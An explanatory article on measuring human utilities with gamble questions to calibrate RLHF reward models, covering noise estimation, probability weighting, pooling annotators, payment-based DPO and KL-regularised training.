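Chen and Liu estimate a utility curve for amounts of money from zero to some maximum, with utilities of 0 and 1 at the ends. They assume that the curve never falls, that its slope has a known limit, and that it is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. They don't assume a specific formula, such as a square root.

There are infinitely many such curves, but the answers depend only on the utilities of outcomes that appear in the lotteries. If the lotteries contain N different outcomes, the developer can estimate N utilities and connect them with straight lines. No other permitted curve fits the choices better.

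The remaining difficulty is that the formula divides one unknown, the utility, by another, the noise scale. Chen and Liu instead estimate the ratio v = u / s for each outcome. This turns the search for the most probable values into a convex problem, which means that standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one. Since the best anchor has a utility of 1, its v equals 1/s. In the medical example, the two gambles give

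v(B) − 0.99 · v(A) = 0 and v(B) − 0.90 · v(A) = 2.2.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives v(A) = 24.4, and then v(B) = 24.2. Dividing both by 24.4 gives u(B) = 0.99, and the noise scale is 1/24.4 = 0.041. This last step requires the fixed anchors, because we cannot separate the size of the utilities from the size of the errors using choices alone.

The fit can break down if one utility curve explains every answer, because the most probable noise scale then shrinks towards zero. Chen and Liu therefore set a minimum for it. The seven consistent answers in the earlier halving search would cause this problem, since they limit u(B) to between 0.984 and 0.992 but contain no information about noise.

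When the answers conflict too much, the best fit instead has infinite noise, which amounts to concluding that the person chose at random. For example, suppose someone refuses a gamble with a 99% chance of A but accepts one with a 50% chance. Whatever the value of u(B), the total expected utility of the chosen options is 0.49 lower than that of the rejected ones. Chen and Liu prove that the best fit has infinite noise exactly when no permitted curve gives the chosen lotteries a higher total than the rejected ones.

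### What the error bounds imply for choosing gambles

With N outcomes spread evenly enough over the range, and K well-chosen comparisons, Chen and Liu prove that the error in the curve of v is at most of the order of

1/N + √(N/K).

The first term comes from drawing straight lines between the measured outcomes, and the second from noise in the answers. Adding outcomes without adding comparisons therefore increases the second term. To halve both terms, a developer would need twice as many outcomes and eight times as many comparisons.

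These bounds describe how the error shrinks, but they are far too loose to serve as a margin of error. They contain a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted noise scale falls. If the developer allows for a noise scale as small as 0.041, this factor exceeds 10²¹. To get a usable margin, the developer could refit the curve to many random resamples of the answers and see how much it changes.

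The bounds are more useful for designing questions. Chen and Liu represent each comparison by the differences between the two lotteries' probabilities for each outcome. A new comparison helps identify the utilities only if its differences aren't a linear combination of those from earlier comparisons. Repeating a question reduces noise but doesn't add an independent comparison. With N outcomes, the developer needs at least N − 1 linearly independent comparisons, ideally very different from each other.

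They suggest working in rounds. In each round, the developer asks N − 1 varied questions about the N current outcomes, plus one that introduces a new outcome. Going from three outcomes to eleven would take 52 questions. The design ignores prior knowledge of the person, which makes it robust but wasteful. For someone with the utilities and noise in the medical example, an answer to the gamble at 99% carries about 40,000 times as much statistical weight as an answer to the gamble at 50%, which they would almost certainly refuse. A developer should choose varied questions that are close to the expected point of indifference.

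### Simulated results

Chen and Liu tested the method on an imaginary investor with a concave utility for sums up to $100,000. They generated random pairs of lotteries with up to three outcomes per lottery and averaged their results over 30 runs. With 50 outcomes, the estimates improved steadily as the number of comparisons rose to 5,000. When they fixed the noise scale at the wrong value instead of estimating it, more data made little difference. Requiring the curve to be increasing and concave reduced the number of comparisons needed, although the investor's true curve had both properties.

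They also compared good and bad sets of questions about 200 outcomes. After 1,000 comparisons, the largest error in v was 0.154 if the comparisons were varied enough to identify every utility, and 0.236 if they were not. With the good set, the largest error was already down to 0.217 after 600 comparisons.

The absolute errors are less encouraging. Chen and Liu gave the investor a noise scale of 10, so the investor would choose $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. These answers are far noisier than those of the people in the experiments described earlier. At this noise scale, the true values of v range only from 0 to 0.1, so an error of 0.154 is larger than the whole range. Setting every v to zero, which treats all the answers as random, would have given a maximum error of 0.1. Errors in v combine errors in the curve with errors in the noise scale, so the estimate of the curve's shape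 may have been more accurate than this suggests. But the simulations don't show how many questions a developer would need to ask real annotators.

### Bending an existing reward model

A chatbot's outputs have no natural order like sums of money, so the developer can rely on the earlier assumption that utility increases with the reward score. If u(y) = f(r(y)), where r is the score, the developer can fit the unknown curve f in four steps:

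1. Choose outputs whose scores cover the range, including the two anchors.
2. Ask people to choose between gambles on these outputs.
3. Find the utilities and noise scale that make the choices most probable, without letting utility fall as the score rises.
4. Connect the points with straight lines, and pass every reward through this curve before training.

For the medical answers, the curve starts at a utility of 0 for a score of 0, and rises to 0.99 at 3 and 1 at 4. The straight line between the first two points gives an output with a score of 1.5 a utility of 0.495. If we estimate from further gambles that this output has a utility of 0.9, we add that point to the curve, and the utility of an output with a score of 2 rises from 0.66 to 0.93. The original reward model doesn't need retraining.

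The developer should be careful about borrowing the concavity assumption. A concave curve represents risk aversion when the horizontal axis is money, but not when it is a Bradley–Terry score. On the medical scale, a concave curve can't put B below 0.75, so it would misrepresent someone whose true u(B) is 0.5. Chen and Liu also give a version that requires only an increasing curve, which is the safer choice here.

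Even this weaker requirement can hide problems, because the fit will force two outputs' utilities to be equal when people's choices between gambles imply a higher utility for the output with the lower score. A large conflict of this kind is evidence that the reward model has ranked the outputs wrongly, which no increasing curve can correct.

The curve is also unknown beyond the anchors. Training often produces outputs with unusually high scores, so it is sensible to keep the curve flat above A until people have judged some of them. A flat curve below C would be dangerous because it would give a fatal answer the same utility as C, so outputs worse than C need the separate gambles described earlier.

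The closest precedent is Lazzati and Metelli's method for learning a person's utility curve from behaviour when the rewards are known. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the curve and computes the best strategy under it. It then lowers the utility of returns that this strategy produces more often than the person's strategy does, and raises the utility of those it produces less often. Repeating these steps makes the person's behaviour look closer to optimal under the estimated curve. They leave open the harder problem of learning the reward and the curve together. A chatbot developer faces a version of that problem, since the reward model is only an estimate.

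### Expected utility or prospect theory?

If people weight probabilities but the fitted model assumes expected utility, the weighting will distort the estimated utilities. Tung and colleagues simulated this with a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. The robot has seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action, they simulated 50 outcomes and recorded five features of each: distance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to move aside, progress towards the goal, smoothness of the path and number of collisions. Each action is therefore a lottery over outcomes, and a fixed set of weights on the features determines each outcome's true reward.

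Tung and colleagues simulated users who compared pairs of actions. Some users followed expected utility, and others followed cumulative prospect theory, with either the typical parameter values from Tversky and Kahneman or stronger ones that multiplied losses by 3. The researchers then trained two learners on the choices. One assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the reward weights together with the parameters of prospect theory. The researchers measured each learner's regret in new scenes, which is how much worse its chosen action was than the user's own choice.

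When users followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner had lower regret because the prospect-theory learner needed more data to estimate unnecessary parameters. When users followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner did substantially better. Its regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher.

No real people took part, and the prospect-theory learner had an advantage because it was given the right family of formulas. The expected-utility learner was also limited to utilities that were linear in the features, so it couldn't have represented curvature even without probability weighting. Low regret shows that a learner can predict which action a user would pick, but not that it has recovered the true reward weights. A developer who regards probability weighting as a mistake needs those weights rather than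 a way to reproduce the user's choices.

### Telling curvature from probability weighting

Standard gambles can't separate utility from probability weighting. Each output has one indifference point, which gives one equation, u = w(p), and any weighting curve w satisfies it if u changes to match. For example, indifference at 99% fits a u(B) of 0.99 with no weighting, or 0.94 with Prelec's curve and γ = 0.61.

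More varied lotteries can help show whether a person weights probabilities. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) points out that, because vNM utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, no objective can be equivalent to both an expected utility and a non-expected utility. So if a person really weights probabilities, their preferences over some lotteries must show it.

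The simplest approach is to add the earlier lottery-equivalent question, in which a 50% chance of B replaces the certain B. The cautious person's answer should be 49.5% without weighting and 45.8% with it. If Prelec's curve is correct, this answer and the original 99% are enough to calculate both γ and u(B).

The calculation needs precise answers, though. If the person gave 47% instead of 45.8%, the estimate of u(B) would rise from 0.94 to about 0.955. If the log-odds of a choice change by 1 for every 4.1 percentage points, as in the first example, it would take about 70 answers near the point of indifference to reduce the standard error to one percentage point.

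If the developer doesn't want to assume a formula for the weighting curve, even unlimited questions of this type are not enough. At indifference between a chance q of B and a chance p of A, with C otherwise,

w(q) · u(B) = w(p).

Squaring both sides gives another weighting curve, w², and another utility, u(B)², that fit just as well. In the example, a u(B) of 0.94 becomes 0.89. Including gambles whose worst outcome isn't C makes it possible to tell the two fits apart. With the original curve and utility, an even chance of A or B is as good as a gamble on A and C with a 0.37% chance of C. With the squared versions, the matching chance is 0.68%. A good set of questions should therefore vary the odds and the worst outcome as well as the output to be measured. The robot's actions in the simulation had this variety because each could lead to dozens of different outcomes.

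### Pooling people with different attitudes to risk

The fits so far each describe one person, but a developer usually needs a single reward for many people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes conflicts in combining preferences across people and situations as central to building RLHF datasets. Differences in people's attitudes to risk add another conflict.

Suppose u(B) is 0.99 for 60% of people and 0.5 for the other 40%. A majority would reject any gamble with less than a 99% chance of A. But the average u(B) is 0.794, so the policy that gives A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time has a slightly higher expected utility (0.80) than always giving B. A pooled fit may match neither the majority's choice nor the average utility. When the chance of A is between 50% and 99%, about 60% of answers would favour B whatever the odds, and this lack of response would appear in the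 fit as noise.

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports averaging utilities across people. It assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, that society's preferences do too and treat everyone symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Society must then rank lotteries by the sum of people's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses this theorem to justify a reward that averages over users, but notes in a footnote that its own utilities concern sure outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's concern lotteries. The theorem requires the kind of utilities that gamble questions measure, so it gives no reason to average scores from single-output choices.

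Gambles still can't show how one person's utilities compare with another's. Setting A to 1 and C to 0 for everyone assumes that the difference between an excellent and a harmful answer matters equally to all. If it mattered twice as much to the cautious group, perhaps because they take more medicines, the weighted average u(B) would be 0.87 and the steady policy would win. The developer has to judge how much weight to give each group, and do so openly.

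Anyone who fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices makes the judgement implicitly. Aouad and colleagues give an example in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 point and 30% prefer the other by much more. If the 30% prefer it by 10 points, the first option is worse by 2.3 points on average, but it still gets about 51% of choices, so the pooled fit ranks it higher. Raising the 10 to 1,000 would barely change the choices, because the minority already chooses the other option nearly every time. Aouad and colleagues prove that, when differences between outputs follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit weights each person by how variable their choices are, so people with strong preferences count for less.

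Their sign estimator replaces the usual training loss with one that counts only how often the model predicts the wrong choice. If people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average, the estimator recovers the order of the average utilities. They tested it on 200 simulated personas based on real people's survey answers, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the personas' preferences. Disagreement with the average preference fell from about 12% to 8%. But utilities don't vary symmetrically in the 60–40 example, and applying the estimator to gambles there would reproduce the majority's view.

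A better method for gambles is to estimate a utility curve and noise scale for each person, using the group's answers where that person's data are limited, and then average the curves. Estimates for noisy annotators will be less certain, but annotators won't lose influence for being consistent.

### The effect on training

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the closed-form solution for the best policy under a KL penalty. This policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β). Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The table compares raw scores with the cautious person's utilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 4.

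| Rewards for A, B and C | KL weight β | A | B | C | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 0 | 1 | 62% | 38% | 0.75% | 0.31 |
| 4, 3.96, 0 | 1 | 38% | 61% | 0.47% | 0.20 |
| 4, 3.96, 0 | 0.047 | 58% | 42% | almost 0% | 0.31 |

With β at 1, the calibrated scale makes B the most common answer and reduces harmful answers by more than a third. But the cautious person's expected utility rises only from 0.9887 to 0.9892, because the new policy also gives far fewer excellent answers.

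Lowering β to 0.047 makes the comparison fairer by letting both policies move equally far from the reference. The calibrated scale then almost eliminates harmful answers while keeping nearly as many excellent ones, and expected utility rises to 0.996. A developer who changes the reward scale should therefore tune β again, because gambles don't determine the unit for measuring utility against KL. These figures describe the ideal solution for three answers, and real training may not reach it.

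The training algorithm could also apply its own nonlinear transformation to the utilities. *CurveRL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, argues that no single utility function is best, because the choice depends on the designer's attitude to risk. It places several common algorithms at different points on a range of risk preferences. Someone who has measured people's utilities would want an algorithm that averages them without transforming them again.

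Uncertainty about the estimated scale is harder to handle. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic reward,

−β · log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average runs over the plausible values of r. If u(B) is equally likely to be 0.94 or 0.99, B's stretched reward is 3.76 or 3.96, with an average of 3.86. The pessimistic reward is 3.855 when β is 1 and 3.79 when β is 0.047.

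Here this adjustment perversely makes the policy accept more risk. Since A and C are fixed anchors, all the uncertainty falls on B. Lowering B's reward amounts to assuming that people are less cautious, so the policy gives fewer adequate answers. If the developer had set A to 1 and B to 0 instead, C would be worth either −16 or −99, and the same formula would move C's value towards −99, making the policy more cautious. The correction therefore depends on which outcomes the developer happened to choose as anchors. Ranking the policies under each plausible u(B), as suggested earlier, avoids this problem.

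## Checking the scale against other measures of preference strength

A scale can reproduce the answers it was fitted to and still mispredict new choices, because the fitted utilities may partly reflect probability weighting or careless reading. The simplest check is to fit the scale without some of the gambles and count how many of the answers to those gambles it predicts.

The held-back gambles must include ones on which rival scales make different predictions. The cautious person from the medical example would choose the adequate answer B over a 50% chance of the excellent answer A with the harmful answer C otherwise. Their calibrated utilities and the Bradley–Terry scores both predict this choice. The two scales disagree only when the chance of A is between 75% and 99%, so most test questions should fall in that range. The developer also needs to know the highest accuracy any scale could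 reach. If people give the same answer to a repeated question 80% of the time, their error rate is about 11%, and even a perfect scale would predict only 89% of their choices. This limit is lower for gambles near the point of indifference.

Measuring the same outputs with different anchors is a stricter test. Suppose the original questions give B a utility of 0.99 and a vaguer answer D a utility of 0.53. If B replaces A as the best anchor, the person should be indifferent between D and a gamble with a 0.53 / 0.99 = 54% chance of B, otherwise C. Someone who gave the same original answers but weights probabilities by Prelec's curve, with γ = 0.61, would be indifferent when the chance of B is 57%. The developer should change the worst anchor too, because a person who weights each probability by its square would pass the test if only the best anchor changed.

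The developer ultimately wants to predict which of two models people would rather have. One way to test the scale is to compare the expected utility it gives each model with the preferences people state after seeing how the models differ. Nobody seems to have run this test on a scale fitted to gambles, but researchers have run similar ones using payments.

### Payments for better answers

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to rank two responses to a prompt and state the most they would pay to get the better one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. In some of the data, the labellers stated the value relative to a reference improvement instead of in money.

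One labeller valued replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a proper list of data structures at 6.34, and a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" at 0.13. These values seem sensible, but on a small set of examples that several people judged, agreement was only about 67%. The labellers reported informally that stating a payment made each example take 6–10% longer. This is much less extra time than a standard gamble requires, which can take seven questions per output.

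To use the payments, Whitfill and Slocum changed the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their version minimises

(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − w)²,

where w is the stated payment and r is the reward implied by the policy's probabilities. On examples held back from training, its squared error in predicting payments was 56% lower than that of ordinary DPO. Pure noise would not have produced this improvement, so the payments contain something that a model can learn. But the comparison favours the new method, which trains on exactly this error, while ordinary DPO never sees a payment.

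Whitfill and Slocum also found that the distribution of payments had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. They treat this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but the evidence is weak because that model doesn't constrain how differences in value are distributed across pairs.

### Predicting which model people prefer

In the experiment with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, labellers compared the responses to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum trained a mixture of the two models on the prompt-level answers and checked whether it gave more weight to the preferred model.

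| Cases | Trained on payments | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 | 90% correct | 83% correct |
| The 48 where the methods disagreed | 92% correct | 33% correct |

The percentages in the bottom row add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct if the labeller had no preference. The figures imply that this happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, the payments led to the preferred model 32 times and ordinary DPO four times. This large difference is good evidence that payments help to decide which prompts matter more.

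Two features of the experiment make the result less certain. Whitfill and Slocum tried several setups and expanded the one that gave promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference. The same labellers supplied both the payments and the final choices, so they might have remembered their payments and added them up.

The experiment also provides little evidence about curvature. If labellers saw all three prompts with both models' answers, they were comparing bundles of known outputs. A person could predict their own choices between such bundles perfectly and still be unsure what chance of a harmful answer they would accept. In a version for gambles, labellers would learn that one of the prompts will come up at random and that one model sometimes fails on it.

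### Training on payments

Whitfill and Slocum next trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preferences simulated with a reward model, whose exact score differences replaced the payments. Training on these differences gave a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO. After 2,000 training steps, the model was already doing better than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows how useful perfectly accurate information about preference strength would be, but human payments are less accurate.

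They then repeated the training with the real payments. Every row of the table except the last gives the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model's implied reward was higher for the response people preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
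| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Ordinary DPO was clearly better on style. Whitfill and Slocum interpret this as effort wasted on unimportant improvements, and the payments did shift training towards the pairs that people valued most. But most of the results are close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also depend heavily on the KL weight β, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, accuracy on all pairs was 50% for ordinary DPO and 65% with payments, and at 0.25 it was 34% for both. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods scored within half a point of each other. The training results are therefore weaker evidence for using payments than the choices between models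 are.

### From money to utility

Whitfill and Slocum prove that unlimited accurate payments would identify the best model, but only if utility is quasi-linear in money. This means that each extra dollar adds the same utility, whichever answer the person receives and however much money they have. Such a person is risk-neutral about money, so they would value an even chance of $20 or nothing at $10.

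Suppose someone would pay $20 to replace C with B and $1 to replace B with A. If quasi-linearity holds, u(B) = 20/21 = 0.952, so this person would accept up to a 4.8% chance of C in exchange for a chance of A. But another person could state exactly the same payments and judge gambles by

1 − e^(−v/10),

where v is the total value of the outcome in dollars. The curve doesn't affect the payments, because buying a definite improvement involves no risk. It does affect gambles. On a scale from 0 for C to 1 for A, this person's u(B) is 0.985, so they would accept only a 1.5% chance of C. They would also value an even chance of $20 or nothing at only $5.66. A few questions about money gambles could therefore show whether the quasi-linear assumption is badly wrong for a particular labeller.

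The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum point to earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments differed little, although a labeller who values answers to somebody else's question may not have a clear price in mind. Payments also depend on wealth. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's payments by their standard deviation, which stops richer labellers from dominating but also removes any real difference in how much people care. Lottery choices, which they leave to future work, would not require labellers to name a price.

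### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

The payments are meant to measure what economists call strength of preference, which is how much more a person values one certain outcome than another. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, use an example about oranges to explain how it differs from vNM utility. Someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. By the usual definition, this person is risk averse, because the gamble offers four oranges on average. But they may value going from none to three as much as going from three to eight. In that case, they value extra oranges less and less, and chance has no effect on their choice.

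If v measures strength of preference and u is vNM utility, the two are related by

u(y) = f(v(y)),

where the curve f expresses the person's attitude to risk itself. When f is a straight line, Dyer and Sarin call the person relatively risk neutral. When f bends downwards, the person wants extra compensation for risk beyond what their strength of preference explains.

To test this, the developer looks for an answer M such that improving C to M matters as much as improving M to A. The person then chooses between M for certain and an even chance of A or C. If they are indifferent, f could be a straight line. If they prefer M, they are relatively risk averse. In the payment example, M would be worth $10.50, halfway between $0 and $21. The person with the exponential curve would choose M unless the chance of A was above 74%.

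Dyer and Sarin report an argument by David Bell and Howard Raiffa that a rational person's f should be either a straight line or an exponential curve. A developer who accepted this could estimate the curve's single parameter from one gamble and then convert thousands of payments into utilities. In the example, indifference at 74% for M implies that u(B) is 0.985, which the developer could check with a standard gamble on B. If the check failed, either the curve would need another form or the payments would be a poor measure of preference strength.

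Strength of preference is hard to measure without assuming part of the result. Dyer and Sarin review three methods. Using lotteries requires assuming that f is a straight line. Using payments works only if the strength of someone's preference between two answers doesn't depend on how much money they have, and the value of the money doesn't depend on the answer. Asking people directly avoids these assumptions, but their reports can't be confirmed by observing their choices.

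They also suggest measuring f on an outcome that suits gambles, such as cost, and applying it to one that doesn't, such as the appearance of a car. For a chatbot, this would mean learning f from money gambles and applying it to text. Recent evidence makes this look unwise. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave people choices between a guaranteed sum and a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10. In one experiment, 254 people also described risky decisions in their own lives and rated pairs of answers from a bolder and a more cautious chatbot. Their answers to a survey about everyday risks predicted which advice they preferred, but their money choices didn't. The stakes were small, and liking bold advice isn't the same as accepting a chance of a bad answer, but a developer should still measure f with gambles on text.

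### Do the two scales really differ?

The gap between strength of preference and utility might come from probability weighting. In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) tested this with 47 economics students and imaginary sums of roughly 5,000 to 26,000 French francs. They measured utility with the tradeoff method, which is unaffected by probability weighting. They also asked the students, without using gambles, for sums that made one increase feel as important as another. The average curves from the two methods were almost the same, with no statistically significant differences.

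The researchers also measured the certain sums that 34 of the students valued as much as various gambles. Gambles with a one-third chance of the better prize gave the same utility curve as before, but those with a two-thirds chance gave a different one under expected utility. Earlier studies had found that people treat a two-thirds chance as about 51%, and using this figure made all four curves agree. An early experiment had found that the two scales matched in only 3 of 29 cases, but like other studies of its time it analysed gambles by expected utility, so probability weighting may have caused many of the differences.

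If this result carried over to text, a developer could learn corrected utilities by asking which improvements matter equally, without any gambles. But finding no significant difference among 47 students doesn't prove that the scales are identical, and money is much easier to compare than medical answers. Abdellaoui and colleagues also tried lottery equivalents, where correcting for probability weighting made the disagreement worse. They suspect that people give answers that are too high when matching probabilities. Comparing standard gambles with lottery equivalents could therefore mislead developers who plan to detect probability weighting that way.

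The choice of scale depends on what f represents. If f comes from misjudged odds, averaging strength of preference may be closer to what people want. If a well-informed person still wants extra compensation for risk, only u will rank policies as that person does.

### Ratings and response times

Ratings and payments can agree closely and still provide no information about f. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four language models without knowing which was which. Participants ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, again hypothetically. The table shows averages relative to a general-purpose model.

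| Model | Rating | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the participant's own preferences | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's preferences | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Given a description of the participant | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

One rating point corresponds to 6 to 8 cents in every row, so the two measures agree on the relative sizes of the differences as well as the order. Individuals were less consistent. A person's favourite was the same under ratings and payments 72% of the time, and under ratings and rankings 69% of the time. Developers should therefore not expect a scale fitted to gambles to match another measure perfectly for each person. Neither ratings nor payments involved any risk, so even if they agreed perfectly, both could differ from vNM utility.

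Response times are another possible measure, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* describes a way to train reward models on such signals. The method first groups comparisons in which the same response time should indicate the same strength of preference, such as those from a single annotator, since some people always read faster than others. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from the fastest answer to the slowest. The reward model then learns to score the chosen response higher in each pair, with a larger gap for comparisons higher in the ranking. Only the order of the times matters, so one long pause has little effect.

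In simulations, this method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. On MultiPref, a dataset of real preferences over text, response times didn't help. The annotators had also answered questions about preference strength and given reasons, which probably obscured how long they took to decide. Their labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved accuracy on another benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed improved it by 3.0 points. But agreement between annotators is a choice frequency, so it has the same weakness as Bradley–Terry scores.

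Better benchmark accuracy only shows that a reward model picks the right response more often. To measure whether the model has learned preference strength, *ResponseRank* introduces the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the utility differences between outputs. People's true utilities are unknown, but a developer could substitute utilities elicited with gambles. Even a high correlation would not show that the two scales recommend the same policy. For the three medical answers, the differences in Bradley–Terry score are 1, 3 and 4, and the cautious person's differences in utility are 0.01, 0.99 and 1. The correlation is about 0.95, but the scales recommend different policies. Testing whether the scale predicts choices between gambles is better because it would expose this disagreement.

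### Could a language model answer for people?

Language models can answer thousands of gamble questions cheaply. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used such questions to study the models' own preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and fitted a utility to each outcome. They also included both lotteries with stated odds and uncertain events such as elections. In more capable models, the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

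In some ways, language models are more consistent than people. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models followed the vNM axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. In detailed tests with money, the small open model Qwen3-4B treated probabilities almost at face value and showed little loss aversion. It nearly always chose by expected value, so it would be a poor substitute for someone who is cautious about money. Consistency can't show that a model has the right utilities, since someone with a u(B) of 0.75 can follow the axioms as well as someone with 0.99.

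A model's lottery answers may not predict its behaviour. Fish and colleagues tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The models' choices between money gambles didn't predict how risky their advice was when people described real dilemmas, but their answers to surveys about risk did. The same pattern appeared in people, though a model need not share any particular person's attitude to risk.

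Kirk and colleagues tested whether a model could replace individuals. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, each participant's background and stated values and asked it to rank the four chatbots. Its average ranking was close to the participants'. But even when it read a participant's conversations, it picked their favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 69% for the participant's own ratings. When it held the conversations itself, it picked the favourite 32% of the time. It also ranked the first chatbot in its list as best 45% of the time, and the last chatbot as best only 7% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to show that they do so for gambles.

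A convincing test would give the model some of a person's gamble answers and ask it to predict the rest. It should predict them nearly as well as the person's own answers do when the questions are repeated. It should also do better than assuming everyone has the group's average utility curve, because the average of a cautious group and a bold one may describe nobody. The test should include odds near people's points of indifference, reverse the order of the options, and use both harmful and harmless outputs. The model must also recognise the harm. If it wrongly believes the two medicines are safe together, it will value C too highly, however consistently it answers.

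Until a model passes such a test, developers can use its guesses as starting points for each person's search. If a guess is bad, the person's own answers can still lead the search to the right value.
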